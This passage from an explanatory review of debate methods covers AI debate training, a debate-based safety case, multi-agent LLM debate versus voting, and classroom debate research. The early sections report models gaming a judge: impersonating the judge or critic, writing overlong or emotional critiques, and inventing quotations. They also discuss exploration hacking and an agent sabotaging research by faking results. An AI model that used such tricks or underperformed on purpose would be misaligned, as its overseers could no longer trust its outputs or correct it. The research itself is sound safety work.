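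The persuasive strategies lost up to 13.9 percentage points less accuracy when the researchers moved from the training questions to new ones, and they often did at least as well on the new questions. The benefit was strongest when there were few training questions, so it may have come largely from avoiding strategies that happened to suit those few. In one run, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues advise against selecting for persuasion alone.

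### A critic that keeps the reward reliable

The strongest evidence for debate training comes from an experiment published in August 2026 by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult competition mathematics. The model played both the proposer, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which argued against it. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was correct and was kept unchanged during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

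The proposer's reward is its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic receives the rest. In the debate training, the researchers used the answer key only to measure results. For comparison, they trained one model on the judge's verdicts without a critic and another on the answer key.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell. The proposer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

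With a critic, the reward rose less and accuracy stayed near its peak. The judge's verdicts also remained reliable for much longer. The researchers measured this reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(correct accepted × wrong rejected − wrong accepted × correct rejected) / √(all accepted × all rejected × all correct × all wrong).

It is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the invented example with the theorem, it falls from about 0.7 to 0, because the judge ends up accepting right and wrong solutions equally often.

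| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% |
| Answer key | 77.30% |

The peak with debate was 2.11 points higher than with the judge alone, and the peak with the answer key was 4.67 points higher than with the judge alone. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key (2.11/4.67). This percentage is imprecise because the researchers trained on the answer key only once. If the true peak with the answer key was 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate closed about 66% of the gap.

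The stability matters more than the small gain of two points. Developers can find the peak only if they have an answer key. On tasks without one, they would not know when to stop training, and a model trained too long without a critic would lose much of what it had learned.

Simpler remedies did not work. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the model learned to fool it even faster. Asking the proposer to write short, numbered steps also made the results worse.

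Tricks for convincing the judge also seem to transfer easily to new problems. The gap between rewards on training problems and new problems was much smaller when rewards were based on the judge's decisions than when they were based on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may make the same exploitable errors on many problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The model then learned to fool it sooner. Letting the proposer reply to the critic raised accuracy nearly to that of debates with the normal judge. The extra reply had not helped the normal judge.

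In another test, the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it did, and sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. By the end of training, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems about as well as other proposers. Training evidently made correct answers more rewarding than following the instruction. But training can probably override an instruction more easily than a harmful goal that a model has already learned.

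### Critics that exploit the judge

The DeepMind results depended on limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues report that the accuracy of the solutions then collapsed. They think debate training will normally lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. But a word limit may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

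Despite the limits, the critic often quibbled about a problem's wording or tried to sway the judge with bold type. It did so even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because winning brought it more reward. With the weakened judge, it often invented quotations from the proposer's solution.

Kenton and colleagues can tolerate some of this because users would receive only the proposer's first answer. They think the critic should act like a lawyer who argues for a client whether or not the client is guilty. However, the same model plays both proposer and critic, and they did not test whether practising false accusations made it less honest in other tasks.

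The judge also made it hard for critics to learn to be helpful. In a separate experiment, a critic rewarded whenever the judge reached the right verdict improved only slowly. Another version, whose reward did not depend on persuading the judge, had learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The model could therefore recognise many errors but had trouble convincing the judge of them.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, found much more judge hacking in a similar experiment. Their proposer and critic were versions of Qwen3-30B, the judge was the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems came from MATH, another set of competition questions. Solutions became more accurate during training. With this judge, debate did better than training without a critic but worse than training on the answer key.

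At the same time, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When it could speak twice, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A judge as capable as the debaters also rejected correct solutions, but less often and later in training.

A model's solutions can improve even if the judge rejects most of them, because the training method compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepted, say, 10% of correct attempts and 2% of wrong ones, the model would still learn to favour the correct ones. It would stop learning this if the critic became equally good at getting both kinds rejected.

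Kenton and colleagues think the choice of problems partly explains the difference between the two experiments. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems, and they believe this led Wells and colleagues to limit its hidden reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). The judge that was as capable as the debaters was almost always right at the start. With few real errors to find, a critic may gain more by inventing some. The DeepMind model still had much to learn as both a proposer and a critic.

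The length of the critiques is probably at least as important. The critics in the MATH experiment could write several hundred words, and DeepMind's critics also dominated the debate when they had no word limit. Speaking last cannot explain the difference by itself, because the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment. DeepMind's judge may also have been better at resisting empty objections. Neither team tested these explanations by changing one factor at a time.

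The MATH results come from a single run of each version, and Wells and colleagues put more work into the debate instructions than the baseline instructions. They suggest penalising critics for objections the proposer can show are spurious, or having both sides give their final statements simultaneously. They do not know whether these changes would solve the problem or only lead critics to find other tricks.

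### Training the critic and choosing the judge

If critics trained to win cause most of the problems, developers could train only the proposer. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* without changing any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers then simulated training by favouring the texts that did best with a weaker judge.

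To favour successful solutions, they calculated what would happen if they drew n of the N solutions at random, allowing repeats, and kept the one with the highest score. If k is a solution's rank, counting from the worst, they would keep it with probability

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n.

With 50 solutions and ten random draws, the judge's favourite has about an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw. More draws therefore select more strongly for what the judge prefers.

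On programming problems, the solutions that the judge favoured were less accurate than average. Adding an ordinary critique corrected this, but selecting the most successful critiques made no clear difference. A critique also reduced judge hacking on formal mathematical proofs, although giving the proposer more room to think helped more than debate did. On visual puzzles, the solutions that the judge favoured without a critique were already about 20 percentage points more accurate than average. Selecting the most successful critiques made almost no difference on either the proofs or the puzzles.

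This suggests that the critic may not need training, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that finished models can be useful critics. But the method can only choose among texts that the model already produces, whereas a model in training can gradually develop new tricks. The main tests also covered only 28 problems. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, critics that were not trained alongside the proposer did not improve on the judge alone, so it remains unclear whether the critic needs training.

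The quality of the judge may also determine how badly training goes wrong. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school arithmetic problems, using eight judges in 12 model-judge pairings and no critic. In every pairing where Wang measured the judge's acceptance rate, it rose after training. The models' accuracy never rose by more than 4 points, and in some pairings it fell sharply. One judge accepted 68% of a model's answers before training and all of them afterward, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 9%.

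Many of the accepted errors were ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. In one solution that a fairly strong judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Wang measured how far a model had fooled its judge with the formula

h = (share of wrong answers accepted now − share at the start) / (1 − share at the start).

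If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at the start and 60% later, h is 0.5. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training had lower h, with a correlation of −0.69.

The size of the judge's lead over the model seemed to matter less than the judge's own ability. In one pairing, the model took about 26 steps to reach an h of 0.5. In another, with a better judge but a smaller lead, it took about 90. This is a reason to use the best judge available instead of merely one more capable than the model in training. Wells and colleagues likewise expect that developers may want their most capable models as judges.

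However, 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of its lead over the model. In all but one pairing, the judge was at least as large as the model. The results therefore provide little evidence about judges much weaker than the models they supervise, which is the situation debate is meant for.

### From debate training to a safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would need to show before trusting a model trained in this way. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, perhaps by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, hands over a paper, and starts afresh after the developers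 reset the data centre. The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training while the model is in use keeps that share from growing too much.
4. With so few errors, the model cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues did not think developers could make this argument convincingly with the methods available in 2025. The later training experiments support some parts of the argument more than others.

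To test the first claim, Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics against opponents from slightly earlier and later stages of training. Both appeared to stop improving before the halfway point of training, and neither seemed to forget what it had learned and then relearn it. This is some evidence that training stabilized, but not that the model had found the best strategy.

A model might also deliberately avoid a successful strategy so that training cannot reinforce it, which is called exploration hacking. For example, a critic might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a reliable safeguard against this a major gap. They suggest several partial checks, such as training the critic further while keeping the proposer fixed, to see whether the proposer's reward falls. Brown, Kirch and colleagues have since tried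 to create models that persistently underperform on some debate topics but not others, so that researchers can study the problem. DeepMind's test with a proposer told to answer wrongly is of little help here, because the proposer was not told to resist training.

The second claim has the weakest support. Even when debate performed best in the DeepMind experiment, about a quarter of the answers were wrong. Many of these were probably honest mistakes on difficult problems, but the safety case treats every wrong answer as if it could do as much harm as possible.

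The second claim also requires that the judge make no serious systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, but critics that win by writing more or inventing quotations are exploiting systematic ones. Developers could easily notice the bias towards long critiques, because the critic won almost every debate. A bias that affected only certain kinds of claim would be harder to find.

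The safety case also assumes a debate protocol that prevents obfuscated arguments, and uses prover-estimator debate as its example. The DeepMind and MATH experiments used much simpler exchanges, so they do not test this assumption. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on prover-estimator debate and report problems with the incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

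DeepMind's results are more encouraging for the third claim. Training that continues while a model is in use needs a reward that stays reliable for a long time, and debate did much better at this than the judge alone. But the experiment used the same kind of mathematics problem throughout, so it did not test whether the reward would stay reliable if the agent's work changed.

The fourth claim depends mainly on what the agent can do. In an invented example, an agent that takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them harmful, would take about ten harmful actions. It would be very unlikely to complete a sabotage plan that needed 50, as long as its errors did not cluster in one run. At an error rate of 25%, it could take about 250 harmful actions.

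## Models that debate one another without a judge, 2023 to 2026

Debate training needs a judge whose errors the models cannot easily exploit. In multi-agent debate, models read one another's answers and then revise their own. This method usually has no judge, because its goal is a more accurate answer, whether or not anyone can check it.

Two groups published versions of the method in May 2023. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, compared it to solving an exam problem in two ways and, if the results differ, going back over both in a mental "debate". They mention the 2018 proposal as the most similar earlier work, but note that people judge its debates. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, called their version "multi-agent debate",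 which researchers now use as the name for the whole family of methods.

### Answer, read and revise

The procedure of Du and colleagues is simple:

1. Several copies of a model (the agents) answer the question independently.
2. Each agent reads the other agents' answers and reasoning, with an instruction to use them as additional advice.
3. Each agent writes an updated answer.
4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds. If they still disagree at the end, the majority answer wins.

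In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly counts 595 gems, while the other makes algebra mistakes and answers 225. After reading the correct solution, the second agent corrects the number of rubies but wrongly subtracts 35 from the emeralds, which gives 560. It needs another round to reach 595.

Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds. On school mathematics problems, a single agent was right 77% of the time, a vote among three agents 81%, and a debate 85%. On sums with six numbers, the figures were 67%, 69% and 82%. Sometimes every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still found the right one, which a vote on the first answers cannot do. But each test had only 100 problems, so the four-point lead over voting in school mathematics could easily be due to chance.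 The debates also used nine responses per problem, compared with three for the votes.

The agents were quick to agree. Instructions that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. Most debates ended in agreement, but the agents sometimes agreed on a wrong answer and confidently confirmed it.

Liang and colleagues wanted to make agents disagree more, because a model that reconsiders its own answer tends to repeat it. In their setup, one agent answers, a second is told to disagree, and a third manages the debate and decides when they have found the solution. The third is a kind of judge, but it is usually another copy of the same model rather than a weaker supervisor.

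Researchers tested debate on 200 questions with tempting wrong answers. For example, how many times does a circle turn when it rolls once around the outside of a circle three times as wide? Many people say three, but the answer is four, because travelling around the larger circle adds one turn. GPT-3.5 answered 26.0% of the questions correctly alone, 29.5% with a vote and 37.0% with a debate. GPT-4 answered 51.0% correctly without debate.

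Most later work uses a debate design similar to that of Du and colleagues. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, finds that researchers adopted this design mainly by convention and seldom compared it systematically with alternatives.

### What a vote achieves without discussion

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

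0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

Without any discussion, a vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time, or 83.7% with five agents. Researchers call voting "self-consistency" when one model supplies all the answers.

The gain depends on the agents making different mistakes. If the second agent copies the first, the two always outvote the third, and the group is right only 70% of the time.

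Less obvious copying also makes a vote less accurate. Suppose each agent reads all three answers and then picks one at random. Each agent is still right 70% of the time, because wrong answers spread as easily as right ones. But the agents now share more of their mistakes, so a vote after this round is right only 71.9% of the time. If they continue, they will eventually all agree, and the group will be no more accurate than a single agent.

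If each agent instead adopts the majority answer, its accuracy rises from 70% to 78.4%. A vote on the first answers would have done equally well, so the gain doesn't show that discussion helped. A fair test therefore has to compare debate with a vote, preferably one that uses the same number of responses.

### Comparisons with voting

Huang, Chen and colleagues made this comparison in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They repeated the school mathematics experiment with the same model and instructions, but used all 1,319 problems in the test set. When the model gave a single answer, it was right 76.7% of the time.

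| Responses per problem | Vote | Debate among three agents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

Debate did slightly better than a vote among three answers, but worse than a vote that used the same amount of compute. Huang and colleagues conclude that this kind of debate is closer to voting than to criticism, except that the models themselves determine the winning answer.

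Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, compared several debate methods with alternatives such as voting on seven sets of questions, again mostly with GPT-3.5. No method was best on all seven, and debate did not reliably beat alternatives that needed less computation. With Liang and colleagues' method, the final answers were worse than the first agent's opening answers, because the second agent had to object whether or not the opening answer was right.

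Smit and colleagues then told the agents what percentage of the time to agree with each other. At 90%, Liang and colleagues' method went from worst to best on medical exam questions. On the questions with tempting wrong answers, the agents did better when they disagreed more. This is plausible, since an objection is more useful when the first answer is probably wrong. But to choose a setting, developers would have to know in advance which kind of question they had. The 90% setting also worked for GPT-4 but not for another model, Mixtral.

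More recent evidence also favours the cooperative version of debate. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that Du and colleagues' method beat single answers on most tests, while more adversarial versions often did not. This does not show that debate is better than a vote among several answers.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, used two small models, seven tests and five agents. They tried three ways of organising the exchange, each with two, three and five rounds. The table gives the average accuracy over all seven tests.

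| Model | Single agent | Best form of debate | Vote on the first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Voting did better than debate with only five responses per question, compared with 15 for a debate in which every agent revises its answer twice. The difference was largest in arithmetic, where a vote among Qwen agents was right 99% of the time, compared with 81% for a single agent and 67% for a three-round debate in which all agents read each other's answers. Voting probably works so well in arithmetic because the wrong answers vary, so few of them win a majority. On medical and common-sense questions, the Qwen debates did slightly better than the vote. On the two tests that Choi and colleagues repeated with a larger Qwen model, the two methods did about equally well.

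### Why discussion may not improve the average answer

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent's belief works like a tally. Suppose an agent starts with 7 points for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, so it gives the right answer 70% of the time. It then reads three answers, each with a 70% chance of being right, and adds one point for each. On average, 2.1 of the three new points go to the right answer, so its expected belief in that answer is

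(7 + 2.1) / (10 + 3) = 0.7.

On average, debate moves an agent neither towards the truth nor away from it, though individual debates can do either. Mathematicians call such a process, whose expected next value equals its current value, a martingale. The result holds only if the answers an agent reads are, on average, as likely to be right as its own.

The theorem also assumes that each answer counts for one point, however good or bad the reasoning behind it. Supporters of debate would reject this assumption, since they expect sound arguments to persuade more often than unsound ones, as they did when people solved logic problems in groups. The theorem therefore shows only that discussion adds nothing on average if the agents cannot tell good arguments from bad ones. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly the same from round to round, which suggests that these small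 models had little ability to do so.

To see how much better debate could be, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers. Average accuracy with Qwen rose to between 82% and 84%. This method requires questions with known answers, and it gives each agent several chances to reach the right one. Two practical substitutes, one of which had agents keep any answer that matched the majority, improved debate but left it slightly less accurate than a plain vote.

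### Training models to use criticism

If models are poor at weighing each other's arguments, developers could train them to do it better. In January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, added this ability to the theory. After reading the other answers, an agent in their model also forms its own assessment of the reasoning. Its belief in the right answer then changes on average by

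δ / (S + C),

where δ measures how much more the assessment favours the right answer than the agent's current belief does, S is the evidence the agent already has, and C is the evidence added in this round. If δ is zero, the agent gains nothing on average, as Choi and colleagues predicted. If it is positive, discussion helps.

S grows with every round, so each new round has less effect. For example, if the agent starts with as much evidence as one round provides and δ stays the same, a first round that adds 6 percentage points is followed by rounds that add 4 and 3. Meanwhile, the agents read increasingly similar material and make more of the same mistakes, so a vote among them becomes less useful. Liu and colleagues measure this with an effective number of agents,

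N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the actual number and ρ is the correlation between their answers. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only about 1.7 independent ones. Together, the two effects explain why accuracy often peaks after a few rounds and then falls.

To increase δ, Liu and colleagues had a model write eight solutions to each mathematics problem. They then showed it one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, in random order, and had it write a final answer. They rewarded the model for each correct answer, both among the eight solutions and in the final step. For comparison, they trained the same model without the second step. The table gives the average accuracy of five copies of Qwen3-8B on four mathematics tests.

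| Training | Vote on the first answers | After one round of debate |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems only | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Solving problems and comparing solutions | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Debate did not help the first model but improved the second model's score by 4.9 points, so models can learn to use each other's solutions. But the debate used ten responses per problem, while the vote used five. On three of the tests, Liu and colleagues also measured a vote among 32 answers from the second model, and it beat the debate on all three. That vote used about three times as many responses as the debate, so it is still unclear which method is better with the same number of responses. The training also needs an answer key, and the questions that judged debate is meant to help with don't have one.

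### Agents that give way too easily

An agent that changes its answer during a debate may not be responding to the other agents. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), models changed more than a third of their answers when they reconsidered them alone. They also conformed in a strict sense, adopting another agent's answer without seeing any reasons for it. This happened in 29% of the cases where a model had kept its answer when reconsidering alone.

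Conformity does most harm when the majority is wrong. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that, on logic problems, agents who started in a correct majority almost always ended up right. The benefit of debate depended on whether agents could overturn a wrong majority, and models differed widely in this ability. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) warns that agents can reinforce one another until they all agree on a wrong answer. Unanimity after a debate is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than unanimity among agents who have not read each other's answers.

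Models trained to reason at length before answering seem less likely to change their answers during a debate. In tests reported in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one such model changed 2% to 6% of its answers, while other models of similar size changed 42% to 90%. On one test, debate raised the model's accuracy from 85% to 90% but used almost 15 times as much text as a single answer. The share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly fell from 93% to 91% after debate, but rose to 94% when the agents revised their answers without reading each other's.

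When agents take turns, the order in which they speak also matters. In *When Order Matters* (September 2026), Xu, Hooi and Qiao had teams of three models, two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, debate for four rounds. They tested ten pairs of models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Alone, the weaker models averaged 41.3% and the stronger ones 62.3%.

| Position of the stronger model | Team accuracy | How often its answer prevailed in a disagreement |
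|---|---|---|
| First | 68.8% | 79.8% |
| Last | 66.4% | 58.8% |

A stronger model gives way more often when it speaks last, after reading two answers from the weaker one. Telling the stronger model to be less agreeable raised the team's accuracy by 1.6 points, while telling it to be more agreeable lowered accuracy by 5.1. But when Xu and colleagues also made the weaker models more agreeable, the stronger model prevailed more often and accuracy fell slightly, which suggests that the weaker models' objections were sometimes useful.

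Discussion was clearly better than a simple vote for these teams, because two copies of the weaker model would usually agree and outvote the stronger one. It also beat a single answer from the stronger model. But the stronger model generated four responses in each debate, so a fairer comparison would be with a vote among several of its own answers.

### Different models and visible errors

Debate is more likely to beat a vote when the agents make different mistakes and have some way to discover them. Du and colleagues tried this by pairing ChatGPT with Google's Bard on 20 mathematics problems. ChatGPT solved 14 alone and Bard solved 11, but together they solved 17.

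Having different models debate one another does not guarantee an improvement. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models debated whether other models' answers were correct. The best team of different models was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for its strongest member alone, because that member abandoned some correct verdicts after debating weaker ones.

The instructions given to the agents may also matter. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that competing agents mislead each other to win, while agents who seek consensus drop useful disagreements too soon. They asked agents to share true and informative points without competing or having to agree. Pairs of different models found errors better this way than with earlier forms of multi-agent debate.

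*From Soliloquy to Agora* (Lin, Ling and colleagues, April 2026) combined different models with an outside check. The task was to turn a written business problem into equations and code for a solver, a program that calculates the best solution. One team of agents used GPT-4o and another used DeepSeek-V3. If the code failed or the solver gave the teams different results, each team read the other's work and revised its own, for up to three rounds.

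In one problem, the teams had to mix two brands of paint as cheaply as possible. One team allowed fractions of a can and found a cost of $68.06, while the other required whole cans and found $78.00. In the first round each team adopted the other's approach, and in the second they swapped back. In the third they agreed on whole cans, which was correct. Both programs ran without errors, so the solver's output showed that the teams disagreed but not which team was right.

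Lin and colleagues report that accuracy on ComplexLP, a set of difficult problems, rose from 54.1% to 79.3% in the first round and reached 81.1% after three rounds. Most of this gain probably does not come from debate. GPT-4o also scored 54.1% working alone, without the team's procedures or its stored examples of solved problems. With these aids, the two teams scored 79.3% and 78.4% before any debate.

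The evidence is stronger on another set of difficult problems. The better team scored 63% before the debate, and the two teams reached 70% together. When a model chose between the two finished solutions instead, accuracy was at most 59%. Both teams started with a wrong answer on 34% of the problems. The debate corrected about a quarter of these, which choosing between the two answers could not have done. Some of these corrections may come from the extra attempts rather than the exchange. On an easier set of problems, a third round lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 92.5%.

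## Debate among students as a way to teach argument

Classroom debate is meant to make students better at arguing, so the most informative studies have students write essays on their own before and after the debates, including some on topics the class has not discussed.

### Constructive controversy

Teachers often avoid disagreement in class. According to *Critical Thinking Through Structured Controversy*, an article for teachers, they see it as divisive, worry that the weakest students will feel humiliated, and lack a method for controlling it.

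The education researchers David and Roger Johnson proposed a method called constructive controversy in 1979. Engineering instructors have used it since the early 1980s, according to *Constructive Controversy in Engineering Undergraduate, Masters, Doctorate, and Professional Settings*. Students usually work in groups of four, split into two pairs. The pairs argue for opposing positions, but the group must reach an agreement. In *Academic Controversies*, Johnson, Johnson and Smith advise teachers to choose a topic with at least two positions that students can support with good evidence, and to prepare a packet of material for each position.

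Suppose the question is whether a growing city should build a coal or a nuclear power station. A group might proceed like this:

1. The teacher assigns Ana and Ben to coal and Carla and Dev to nuclear power, whatever they think themselves. Each pair reads its packet and prepares the best case it can.
2. Each pair presents its case while the other pair takes notes.
3. The pairs criticise each other's case and defend their own. Ana and Ben ask where the city will store radioactive waste. Carla and Dev ask how many people will fall ill from the smoke.
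4. The pairs swap sides. Ana and Ben now have to argue for nuclear power as convincingly as they can, and Carla and Dev for coal.
5. All four drop their assigned positions and write a joint report. They might recommend nuclear power if the city can find a storage site, or reject both options.

The swap gives students a reason to listen carefully in the earlier steps, because they will soon have to argue the other side themselves. Nobody picks a winner. According to Annenberg Learner, the teacher watches the groups, helps them with the subject and the skills of disagreeing, and holds each student accountable.

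Reviews report that debate benefits students, but the size of the benefit depends on what the comparison students were doing. In *Can conflict be constructive?*, Smith, Johnson and Johnson gave 84 sixth-graders material on both sides of two issues. Some argued opposing sides in groups, others worked in groups that sought agreement, and the rest studied alone. If students who argue learn more than students who study alone, it may simply be because they talked to somebody. Groups that seek agreement are a better comparison because their members also talk.

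This stricter comparison does not always favour controversy. In *Effects of controversy on learning in cooperative groups*, Smith and colleagues had 36 engineering students spend five days on hazardous waste and five on coal and nuclear power. Students learned about as much in groups that sought agreement as in groups that argued, and the researchers concluded that controversy had done no harm. But with so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

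### Kuhn's dialogue curriculum

The psychologist Deanna Kuhn has studied what happens when students argue regularly for months or years. In her 2003 experiment with Udell, students who argued with classmates over 16 sessions came to use more counterarguments than students who did not. Kleiman, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *ArguAgent*, a paper on using AI to form discussion groups.

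Kuhn and Crowell (2011), in *Dialogic Argumentation as a Vehicle for Developing Young Adolescents' Thinking*, tested a three-year version at a public middle school in the north-eastern United States. The students were 11 or 12 at the start and had two 50-minute lessons a week. They covered only four topics a year, such as whether parents should be allowed to teach their children at home. Students chose their own sides, unlike in the Johnsons' procedure.

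Each topic took about 13 lessons. In the first three, students who agreed with each other wrote their reasons on cards, ranked them, and tried to predict what the other side would say. They then paired up with someone from their own side, and over the next six lessons each pair argued by text chat against six opposing pairs. While they waited for a reply, they studied the transcript on their screen. For a worksheet, they picked out an argument, found the other side's answer to it, and tried to think of a better response.

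After two more lessons of preparation, the class held a spoken debate in which students took turns in a "hot seat" for three minutes each. An adult then went through a diagram of the debate with the class, awarding points for effective counterarguments and subtracting them for unsupported assumptions. Finally, each student wrote an essay on the topic.

The researchers also offered the students evidence in the form of questions with short answers, but the students showed little interest in it during the first year. By the end of the second year, they were writing all the questions themselves, and in the third year they wrote 50 for one topic.

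Two classes followed this programme. A third class at the same school discussed similar issues with a teacher and wrote 14 essays a year, compared with four in the debate classes. At the start and after each year, all three classes wrote about whether teachers should all earn the same or earn more with experience, a topic outside the programme.

Kuhn and Crowell checked whether students criticised the opposing position as well as supporting their own. A student who favoured paying teachers for experience might argue that experienced teachers would leave if everyone earned the same. Kuhn and Crowell also checked whether students conceded weaknesses in their own position or strengths in the other.

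| Share of students | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticised the other side, debate classes | 35% | 67% | 79% | 79% |
| Criticised the other side, comparison class | 35% | 38% | 19% | 29% |
| Made a concession, debate classes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Made a concession, comparison class | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Students had written about teacher pay several times by the end, so the researchers added an essay on a new topic, assisted suicide. In the debate classes, 73% of students criticised the other side, compared with 29% in the comparison class and 24% at a similar school. The debate students also listed more questions they would want answered before making their argument (4.2 on average for teacher pay, compared with 0.3). A smaller study of the next year's intake produced similar results after two years.

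The comparison students had much more practice at writing essays, so practice alone does not seem to teach students to address the other side. But the difference in criticism of the other side became statistically significant only in the second year, and concessions appeared only in the third.

With just three classes, some of the difference could also come from the teachers or the mix of students. The essays measured whether students dealt with opposing arguments, which they had practised, rather than whether they reached better conclusions.

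Kuhn and Crowell acknowledge that they cannot tell which parts of the programme mattered. It combined chat, partners, worksheets, evidence and competition. They cite other work in which students who argued without a partner gained less.

### Whether the other person has to disagree

*Contemplating the Opposition* (Iordanou and Kuhn, 2019) isolated the role of the opponent, one part of the programme. The study involved 131 pupils aged 10 and 11 in six classes taught by the same teacher at a school in southern Europe. The question was whether the country should produce electricity from gas or solar energy.

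All the pupils prepared for a class debate over twelve 90-minute lessons. In eight of these, each pair had a text conversation with another pair. In randomly chosen classes, the other pair always held the opposite view. In the rest, both pairs were on the same side and planned together how to answer their opponents. Everyone eventually read the same 24 facts about energy, which the pairs uncovered three at a time.

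Among the pupils who faced opponents, the share who used evidence at least once in their essays to support or attack a claim rose from 68% before the lessons to 94% afterwards. Among the pupils who talked only with their own side, it stayed at just over 60%, because many copied out a fact without connecting it to a claim. The difference between the two changes narrowly missed statistical significance.

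The result was clearer on a ban on cigarette sales, a topic the classes had not discussed. The average number of claims with evidence rose from 1.5 to 4.4 among pupils who had faced opponents, and from 1.4 to 2.7 among the others.

Iordanou and Kuhn followed 44 of the pupils for a second year, with genetically modified food as the new topic. The table gives the share of pupils whose essays contained each kind of argument at the end of each year.

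| Argument in the essay | Year 1, opponents | Year 1, own side | Year 2, opponents | Year 2, own side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic discussed: criticises the other side | 62% | 63% | 79% | 52% |
| Topic discussed: admits a weakness in own side | 15% | 3% | 53% | 9% |
| Topic discussed: admits a strength in other side | 9% | 3% | 53% | 9% |
| Cigarettes: criticises the other side | 18% | 5% | 32% | 5% |
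| Cigarettes: admits a strength in other side | 2% | 3% | 26% | 5% |

In the first year, pupils learned to criticise the other side on the topic they had studied even without an opponent. The largest differences appeared in the second year, when pupils who had faced opponents were much more likely to make concessions. However, the second year included only two classes, one in each condition, so any other difference between them, such as a few unusually able pupils in one class, would look like an effect of having opponents.

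The pupils' choice of facts suggests how opponents may have helped. In the first four conversations, four of the six observed pairs with opponents mainly looked up facts about the other side's energy source, while none of the six observed pairs without opponents did. All the pupils knew they would eventually face the other side in the class debate, but this influenced them less than meeting an opponent in every lesson.

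Iordanou and Kuhn took their question from John Stuart Mill, who argued in 1859 that people need to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them. Their experiment does not quite test this, because it compared sincere opponents with no opponents. Classmates who argue an assigned side, as in the Johnsons' procedure, might be just as useful. Research on devil's advocates in firms, however, suggests that sincere dissenters make other people think harder. Whether an opponent needs to be sincere also matters for AI systems that take the place of a human opponent.

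### Arguing to win and arguing to decide

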